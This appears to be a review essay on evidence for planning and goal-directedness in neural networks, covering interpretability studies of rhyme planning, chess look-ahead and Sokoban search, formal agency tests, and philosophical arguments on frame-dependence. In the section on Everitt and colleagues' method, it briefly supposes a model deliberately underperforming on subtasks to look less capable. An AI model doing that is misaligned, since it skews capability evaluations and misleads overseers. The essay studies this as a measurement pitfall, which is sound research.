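A language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time, but predicting the next word can require information about later words. In the online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what we call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model needs to have already selected a noun that starts with a vowel.

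Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a longer-range example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, small model from Anthropic. They gave it a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was already active in the model before it began the next line, which it ended with that word.

The researchers then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The early representation therefore influenced the whole line, including the words before the rhyme.

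*What's the Plan?*, a 2026 follow-up, describes this study as qualitative and uses much simpler techniques that work on many models. It finds that steering a model's internal state can change the rhyme it uses or its answer to a question. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one model or method. Like the chess experiments, the finding is evidence that models represent the future. But the aim of rhyming comes from the prompt, so we learn little from it about any objective the model has in general.

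### Comparing more than one plan

The rhyming experiment hints at alternatives, since "habit" was available when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But a model can have a second candidate available without scoring both and choosing the better one.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the earlier work on Leela. It finds that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. How it does so varies greatly from position to position. Considering several sequences is closer to search, though a network could represent them without using one objective to rank them.

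The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers hadn't given it a model of the game to plan with.

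They first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how plans formed in the agent's internal state, and finally altered those plans, which changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra calculation before it acted. We would expect this if the agent used the extra time to improve a plan, whereas extra time would not improve a fixed set of responses.

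The agent's method also closely resembled *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the starting point and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. With three options at each step, a forward search for a ten-step route may have to examine 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two five-step searches examine only 2 × 3⁵, or 486. Bush and colleagues inferred the resemblance from a qualitative analysis, so it is less certain than their finding that the plans affect behaviour. Still, their agent comes closer than the chess network or the language model to the kind of search that the strict definition requires.

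### Is there an objective behind the plan?

A mesa-optimiser also needs an objective that ranks its options. In the chess network, even successful look-ahead doesn't always determine the move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped early, at each of its 15 layers in turn. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Similar filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting isn't rare.

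When they repeated Jenner's three tests on the forgotten puzzles, the results were similar, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the future moves of the winning line, and these representations still raised the probability of the right first move, but other parts of the calculation outweighed them. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. The later layers increasingly shifted the network towards safe play, and when the researchers steered it away from this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation of what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the steered network would play better in general, because most of these puzzles reward aggression.

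The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose, so comparing the estimates for the two moves would nearly always have corrected the mistake. The network can look ahead and evaluate positions, but it doesn't reliably choose the move that leads to the position it rates higher. This makes it hard to describe the network as simply searching for moves that maximise its estimated chance of winning. A mixture of look-ahead and learned habits fits the evidence better.

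The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for a stable objective, since its plans lead to boxes on marked squares. But as with the red doors, several objectives could produce the same plans in the levels it trained on. To show that one of them guides the search, researchers would have to find where the agent represents that objective, change it there, and check that the agent's plans change to match across many different levels. Bush and colleagues changed the plans directly, which shows that the agent acts on its plans but doesn't show what it uses to choose them.

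## Tests for whether a system pursues a goal

Researchers would have to look inside the network to find the objective behind the Sokoban agent's plans. But people attribute goals to dogs and drivers just by watching what they do. Three formal tests, all drawing on Dennett, are meant to make this kind of judgement precise. Two measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, and the third checks whether the behaviour would change if its effects changed.

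### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule that leads straight from the system's inputs to its outputs. An *agent* description names a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves that goal in its surroundings. The test needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of possible device rules and a set of possible goals. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

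probability of an agent = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent descriptions, averaged together, and D is its probability according to the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of cell ahead and the last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, so a device can face 24 situations. The first time a situation comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in that situation n times and always made the same move, the probability of it making that move again is (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 40% after one visit and 70% after six.

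Each agent has one of four possible goals, one for each balloon. It takes a shortest route to its balloon except when it makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes, so the calculation averages over all possible error rates and then over the four balloons.

Each result is a *negative log-likelihood*, −ln of the probability that a description gives to the whole path. Lower is better, and if the two values differ by d, the odds are eᵈ to 1 in favour of the description with the lower value.

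| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For the wall-following path, the odds are about 100 billion to 1 that it is a device. In the circling case, the four balloons explain the moves worse than random guessing, which would score 34.66 over the 25 moves.

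The odds measure confidence that the triangle is an agent, not how well it pursues its goal. The meandering path to a balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 for an agent, far higher than the direct path, mainly because its greater length provides more evidence.

The odds also assume equal priors. An observer who initially put the probability of an agent at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 49% after seeing the straight path.

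The list of goals matters even more. Someone watching the wall-follower might say that it wants to avoid walls, but that isn't one of the four goals. The result therefore shows only that a simple reaction explains the path better than a desire for balloons. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description scored 64.49 and the agent description 92.14, which gives odds of about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.30, which favoured the agent description by an even larger margin.

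On the random path, both descriptions do worse than plain guessing, which would score 138.63. The test still gives a 92% probability of a device, because it has no option for "neither".

Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that considers every program a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. A device program could then contain a planner and a goal, so the agent description's advantage could never exceed the penalty for the planner's added length. Penalising slow programs as well counts against device programs that plan. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, though the mathematics doesn't determine how heavy it should be.

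### How much does the goal help?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, rather than sorting systems into two categories. Calculating the score requires the system's behaviour, a way to try out other behaviours in the same surroundings, and a candidate goal in the form of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number.

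1. For each level of success at the goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves that level. This models a system that pursues the goal with a certain competence and has no other habits.
2. Pick the level whose model best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the result of predicting that every action is equally likely.

For a single decision, the score is therefore

average of ln(model's probability for the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions).

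If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and can smell which side the cheese is on. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The models then go towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures competence. When β is 0 the model moves at random, and when β is large it nearly always goes to the cheese.

If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of β is ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess it is ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

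A mouse that always goes left scores zero for pursuing cheese if the cheese is on the left only half the time. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as the perfect cheese-seeker, because β can be negative and a model with a large negative β predicts the avoidance exactly. The equal scores fit what MacDermott and colleagues intend to measure, which is how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, since a mouse can't miss the cheese every time without responding to where it is. The researchers mention that the two mice could easily be told apart by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Even then, a mouse that dislikes cheese would get the same score as one that wants it but misreads the smell.

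MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best possible behaviour for goals of different sizes on a grid with a cliff along one edge. This behaviour scored 37.8 nats when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when any of three squares did. The score fell because more behaviours do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. When a program instead searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, the score stayed between about 32 and 36. This was because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicts better than the official one. The best description of what a system pursues may therefore differ from its official goal even when it pursues the official goal perfectly.

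The score depends heavily on which outcomes we choose to measure. The mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of going left, and any system without randomness gets it for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model against its own output. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system is steering an outcome that nobody thought to include.

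They also prove that the score doesn't distinguish ends from means. If a woman's savings decisions affect whether she can buy a house only by changing her bank balance, she will score at least as high for pursuing the balance as for pursuing the house.

### Would it adapt?

Suppose a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. If we describe its size as a choice, it is the best choice for stopping the water, but the rock isn't trying to stop anything. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's test may count objects like this rock as agents because it considers only what a system actually does. The same objection applies to MacDermott's score, which reaches its maximum for any uniquely best choice.

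Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their *policy* (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It tries to go left or right, but sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side. The experimenter varies how often the mouse slips and where the cheese tends to be, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

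| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse tries to go right | Chance of cheese if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 42% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should try to go right in the first case and left in the second and third. The other two cases show how an experimenter could miss this switch. If she reverses both settings at once, right is the best choice again, so the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it noticed the changes. If she makes the ice only a little more slippery, right is still the best choice. The procedure therefore changes one thing at a time, by enough to alter the best action.

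Two further experiments show what the adaptation is for. If the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting anything, the mouse should stop adapting. If she leaves the ice alone but makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. This would show that the mouse valued its position only as a way to get cheese. The test can therefore distinguish ends from means, which MacDermott's score can't.

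Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure correctly identifies agents, decisions and goals relies on many assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. Real animals are slower and less consistent. If a mouse wanted cheese but couldn't learn that the ice had changed, the procedure would classify it as a non-agent, like a rock.

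MacDermott, who worked on both tests, and his colleagues point out that the causal test also requires someone to label certain variables, such as the chance of slipping, as *mechanisms*. The same mouse can appear in a causal diagram with or without these labels, and the test finds an agent only when the labels are included. The researchers also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that their score can change a great deal when circumstances change, and suggest that experiments like Kenton's might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that happen to fit its behaviour so far.

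### The thermostat and its designer

Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat borderline, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". Kenton's test gives a definite answer, but it depends on what we count as the system.

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring unchanged. On a cold day the thermostat closes its switch, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change in what its action does, so by this test it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the switch would run a cooler, they would have made it close when the room was too warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

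Adaptation differs from the recovery that Flint's definition requires. A thermostat can correct a change in the temperature, but it can't adjust to a change in how its switch affects the temperature.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a system trained by trial and error usually can't respond after training if its actions start to have different effects, but that retraining it in the new conditions would produce a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Language models, however, can use information in a prompt even when their parameters are fixed. If a model is told in the prompt that "left" and "right" have swapped meanings, it may adapt without retraining, in which case the model itself passes the test.

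A newly hatched cuckoo fails the same test, because it would go on pushing eggs out of the nest even if this no longer brought it more food. Its lineage might pass, since selection could remove the habit over many generations. But selection has no designer who would know about the change, and a fitness valley may keep it from reaching the best response. Adaptation by the process that made a system is therefore poor evidence that anybody intended the result. To apply the test, we have to say whether the adaptation should happen within one individual's life, during its training or over its ancestry.

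### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They support this partly with technical counterexamples, most of them to MacDermott's score.

In one example, the mouse is on a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But the score in this case is zero. Since all behaviours are equally successful, the most random of them is to choose every action with equal probability. The model is then identical to the random guess, so the difference between them is zero.

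Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, because a zero means that the situation provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. It may still want cheese very much. A stone that can't move similarly scores zero because it has only one possible action.

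In another counterexample, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. Their doubt is reasonable because the proof states its condition in terms of causal links, but the step that produces the zero requires only that every behaviour has the same expected utility. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every behaviour meets that requirement and the score is zero. If utility also depends on the time of arrival, the routes may differ in value and the score may be positive. Part of the objection therefore still holds, because someone has to decide what utility depends on.

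Besides scoring the mouse in its current environment, an experimenter can put some cheese on the grid, or open a route that avoids the black hole, and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

The last counterexample is more serious. Two mice look for the same cheese, and each takes account of what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a diagram with a loop, in which each mouse's decision influences the other's, but MacDermott's method requires a diagram without loops.

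If the mice move at the same time, however, neither can see the other's move before choosing. Their moves then needn't form a loop, but their strategies do, because the best strategy for each depends on the other's. Kenton and colleagues allow loops of this kind. They also apply their procedure to a common design for learning programs, in which a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* picks the action with the highest estimate. If an action's effects change, the critic adjusts its estimates to match the rewards, and the actor changes only because those estimates have changed. The test therefore identifies two agents with different goals. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the world.

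Rajcic and Søgaard mention another remedy, which is to use *multi-agent influence diagrams* to look for an equilibrium, where neither mouse could do better by changing only its own strategy. They object that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is manageable for two mice and one piece of cheese, but it would be an obstacle for a market with thousands of traders. We could avoid this problem by treating one mouse's strategy as a fixed part of the other's surroundings, but the resulting score would apply only while that strategy stayed the same.

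### Unable or not trying?

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may reach the cheese 80% of the time because it can't do any better. Another with a perfect sense of smell may get the same result because it often doesn't bother. MacDermott's method gives both 0.19 nats.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two cases by defining goal-directedness as

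(actual result − random result) / (best result the system is capable of − random result).

With 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, both mice average 0.6, and a random mouse averages 0. If the first mouse can identify the right side only 80% of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The second mouse could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach might deal with their stone and black hole, but in both cases the best result equals the random one, so the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

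The difficult part is finding out what a system is capable of. Everitt and colleagues did this by splitting a task into smaller ones. They gave language models three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Measurements were typically off by 10%, but the models could repeat them and take the average. Separately, the researchers asked each model just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would have built if it had estimated every block that accurately.

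A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm high on average. Suppose a model's measuring skills would let it reach 17.4 cm, but it reaches only 16.2 cm. It has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so it scores 0.5. A model with weaker measuring skills that could reach only 16.2 cm, and does, scores 1 for a tower of the same height.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level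 its abilities allowed. These models are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The finding more likely to last is that goal-directedness and good performance did not always go together. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build.

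The method relies on systems doing their best in the small tasks. A system that deliberately measured badly in those tasks would appear less capable than it was, which would shrink the bottom of the fraction and make the system seem *more* goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the system knows how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise it may fail because it plans badly. They measure pursuit only of the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to give short answers, it could be skipping measurements because it is consistently pursuing brevity.

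### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Observation alone can show which of several candidate goals best predicts a system's behaviour under the observed conditions. It can't distinguish between goals that would lead to the same actions in those conditions, such as seeking doors and seeking red things in mazes where every door is red. Goals are also harder to infer from observation when the system may have false beliefs, like the mouse that misreads smells. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

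Painting red doors blue can show whether a system seeks doors or red things. Such interventions can also rule out lucky accidents like the rock. But each experiment tests only the changes that somebody thought to make, and a system that fails to adapt may have no goal, or it may have failed to detect the change or to work out a response.

Arghal and colleagues showed that a small change to a task can reveal more about what a system pursues. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate fully visible grids. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time, and it seemed to pursue the key only as a means. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys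 with progress in games. By Kenton's standard, the model's policy had adapted to the missing door, but not completely.

Examining a model's internal state can help explain such failures. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal state, and got about 70% of the cells right. The maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids they placed the goal within two steps of its real position on average. On average across the conditions they tested, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

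Some of those matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did, with about 82.5% of the moves optimal on the map and about 87% on the grid. Arghal and colleagues put this down to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess about where the model and its goal were. When they allowed for several possible positions, the maps matched more of the moves than the real grid did, though allowing more positions makes it easier for a move to match.

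Rajcic and Søgaard had less success looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then tried to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to identify it. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to have the same signature in every network. But they compared the raw parameters of many separate networks, whereas Arghal probed the activity inside a single network as it worked on a task, so their result doesn't imply that Arghal's method fails.

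A probe can also find information that the system doesn't use. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal state with parts from a run in which either the model or its goal was in a different place. Replacing one layer at a time, at the text positions they had probed, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the model's answer. In Leela's chess network, by contrast, altering the information about a single square often changed the move. So GPT-OSS-20B contains a rough map of where its goal is, but nobody has yet shown that it uses this map to choose its moves.

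## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description

To test the mouse on the ice, someone first had to decide what counted as the mouse, which variables to record and which goals to consider. These choices make up the observer's frame. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame, and that the choice is arbitrary. If they are right, "Is a thermostat an agent?" can't be answered without a frame, just as "Is Paris far away?" can't be answered without a starting point.

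### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues start from a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, under which an agent must meet four conditions. They argue that we can't check any of the four without making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

The first condition is that an agent has a *boundary* between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, we could count the whole neural network and the random number generator as part of a learning program, or only the last few layers of the network. The choice of boundary can change quantities such as the program's best policy.

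An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and his colleagues try to make this distinction precise with a causal test, but they note that the test gives an answer only for a particular set of variables.

The third condition is having a *goal*. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal under which every outcome is worth zero fits any possible behaviour, because every action is then optimal.

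Finally, an agent *adapts* its behaviour in pursuit of its goal. A program may change its output when its input changes, but never change the rule that maps one to the other. Some observers will call such a program adaptive and others won't.

### Does the choice have to be arbitrary?

Velocity also depends on a frame, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither is her "real" velocity, but once we choose a frame, we can measure her velocity in it, and the measurement can be wrong.

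Abel and colleagues' argument doesn't make the choice of frame arbitrary. They write of "plausible" boundaries and "plausible" causal variables, which implies that some are implausible. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one could pick whichever best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. If that works, the choice has a rational basis. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the system alone doesn't determine the frame.

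What we count as part of an agent often depends on the question we are asking. Suppose a blind woman walks with a cane. It makes sense to count the cane as part of her when we predict how far from a wall she will stop, but as part of her surroundings when we predict what she will do if it snaps.

The dispute about adaptation also looks less serious on inspection, because both observers agree that the program's output changes and that its rule doesn't. They can report both facts without using the word "adaptive".

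A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour because it gives us no reason to expect one move over another. Suppose a mouse has four possible moves at each step, only one of which is best, and takes ten steps straight to some cheese. Under that goal, the path has a probability of about one in a million. If we assume instead that the mouse wants cheese and makes the best move 90% of the time, the probability is 35%. Both goals are consistent with the path, but the evidence favours the second by more than 300,000 to 1.

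The comparison with velocity is limited because nobody has provided a rule for converting agency from one frame to another. Anyone can convert a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's by adding 30, and two passengers' velocities differ by the same amount in both frames. Abel and colleagues say they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved their main claim. Until there is a conversion rule for agency, two observers with different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree.

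The results of experiments are probably the best candidates for facts that stay the same when the frame changes. With the thermostat whose heater someone replaced with a cooler, the frame affects whether we take its failure to adapt as evidence against agency, but not what the switch does.

### A demon at the door

Samengo (2017) reaches a similar view through physics in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. A goal-directed system ends up in much the same state from many starting points, so its final state no longer shows where it began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about its starting point must have gone somewhere the observer isn't tracking, like the energy of a ball that has come to rest in a valley.

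Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose there are 100 molecules. At first each could be on either side, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, but eventually they are all on the left. The gas has lost 100 bits of *entropy*, which here measures how many arrangements are possible. Someone who watched only the gas could say that it "wants" to shrink, and would predict its behaviour well. But the demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecules started. If we count the demon as part of the system, the total entropy hasn't fallen, and by Samengo's criterion there is no goal.

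She thinks observers draw such borders all the time, and writes that "components know nothing, observers do." We call the part that grows every spring the plant, and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn. We define a species by the survivors and ignore the dead.

Borders matter, but an observer can't produce a goal just by drawing a border. Suppose the door stays open and there is no demon. After a while, about 50 of the 100 molecules will be on the left. If we now define "the agent" as those 50, it seems to have achieved something, since its parts began all over the box and ended up on one side. But if we repeat the experiment, only about half of those same 50 will finish on the left. Samengo requires such a check. A car doesn't count as self-driving until it has reached its destination from various places and in different traffic. So the observer chooses the border, and then has to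 test whether the thing inside it keeps reaching the goal.

Samengo also claims that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. This seems too broad, because a cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools to room temperature. She partly answers the objection by adding that observers ascribe agency only when it makes prediction easier. If the demon takes weekends off, for example, the theory that the gas wants to shrink fails every Saturday. Someone who sees hidden intentions behind everything will also predict badly. Observers don't decide how well a description predicts, so her view depends less on them than her slogans suggest.

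### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Besides their counterexamples with the stone and the black hole, Rajcic and Søgaard have a more general argument against objective measurement, based on how finely we specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and there is no general way to tell whether a system is pursuing the goal with that condition or without it. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a system fits a particular model.

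Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can replace the cheddar with mozzarella, or offer the mouse cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 versions of the goal, but ten experiments could in principle be enough to pick one out. We could always add another condition, though, so no list of experiments will be complete.

But a goal can be real without being precise. Someone who wants a sandwich may have no view about the filling. She still wants a sandwich, and an observer doesn't have to decide the filling for her. The argument shows that we shouldn't describe a goal more precisely than the system's behaviour supports.

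Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, so a researcher who examined its brain might find a representation of yellow and none of cheese. Its internal states alone would then not reveal its goal, so we have to study the mouse together with its surroundings, as Flint does with the robot and the vase.

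Their conclusion about measurement doesn't follow, though, because fit with a model is a relation, and relations can be objective. For example, whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion.

They recommend simulating agents in realistic environments and watching for features such as persistence, instead of detecting particular goals. But to recognise persistence, someone has to decide which outcome the system is persisting towards, which brings back the problem of the frame. They are more convincing when they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

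### Patterns worth betting on

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain how a pattern can be real even though seeing it depends on one's point of view. He starts with a 900-dot picture of five black bars. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on" is much shorter, although we also have to list any dots that are the wrong colour. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

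The saving shrinks as the picture gets noisier. With the most efficient code for the exceptions, the cost on top of the short description of the bars is roughly:

| Share of dots that are the wrong colour | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 420 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% the bars save nothing, and by Dennett's test they are no longer there.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Some arrangements move across the grid, and an arrangement of about ten trillion cells could run a chess program. We could predict that arrangement perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every step. Treating it as a chess player and looking for its best move would take far less work, but the prediction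 would sometimes be wrong.

So the chess player is real in the sense that anyone who misses it has to do far more calculation. But Dennett doesn't think there is always a single correct pattern. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her well, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Neither can find anything in these failures that would improve his own account. Dennett says there may then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

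The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never disagree about the temperature, whereas Brown and Jones may make opposite predictions about what Ella will do. Their accounts depend on the observer more strongly than velocity does, because one observer's measurement of velocity can be converted into another's, but Brown's account can't be converted into Jones's. Most ways of interpreting Ella would still fail to predict what she does, much as astrology fails to predict events. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but not by betting on them.

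One objection to Dennett is that a simple description needn't be a compressed version of a complicated one. "White will take the queen" doesn't tell us which of the ten trillion cells will be on. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines this part of Dennett's case. Dennett can reply that we often want only an approximate copy of the complicated description, but then someone has to decide which details to leave out.

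Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. Suppose someone claims that a rock is playing chess and produces a table that matches each successive state of the rock to a move in a famous game. The table needs a separate entry for every state, whereas a compact rule connects a chess computer's memory to the positions of the pieces. The test gives us a reason to say that the computer plays chess and the rock doesn't, and that reason depends much less on who is looking.

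### Would a mechanism settle it?

Other researchers think that we should look for agency in how a system works. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we can't distinguish an agent from something that merely acts like one. They sort systems into three classes:

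- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, so past inputs affect their response, but they always follow the same rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to their past activity.

A Class III system produces a response R = T(I) to an input I, then uses R to update T. Kagan and colleagues claim that only such systems can be agents, though they don't claim that all of them are.

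They demonstrated the difference with simulations of a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. When they plotted its output against a repeating input, the plot retraced the same loop, which showed that the memristor had memory although its rule stayed the same. When they added a mechanism that adjusted its sensitivity, the loop gradually drifted. Researchers could look for the same drift in living neurons or software.

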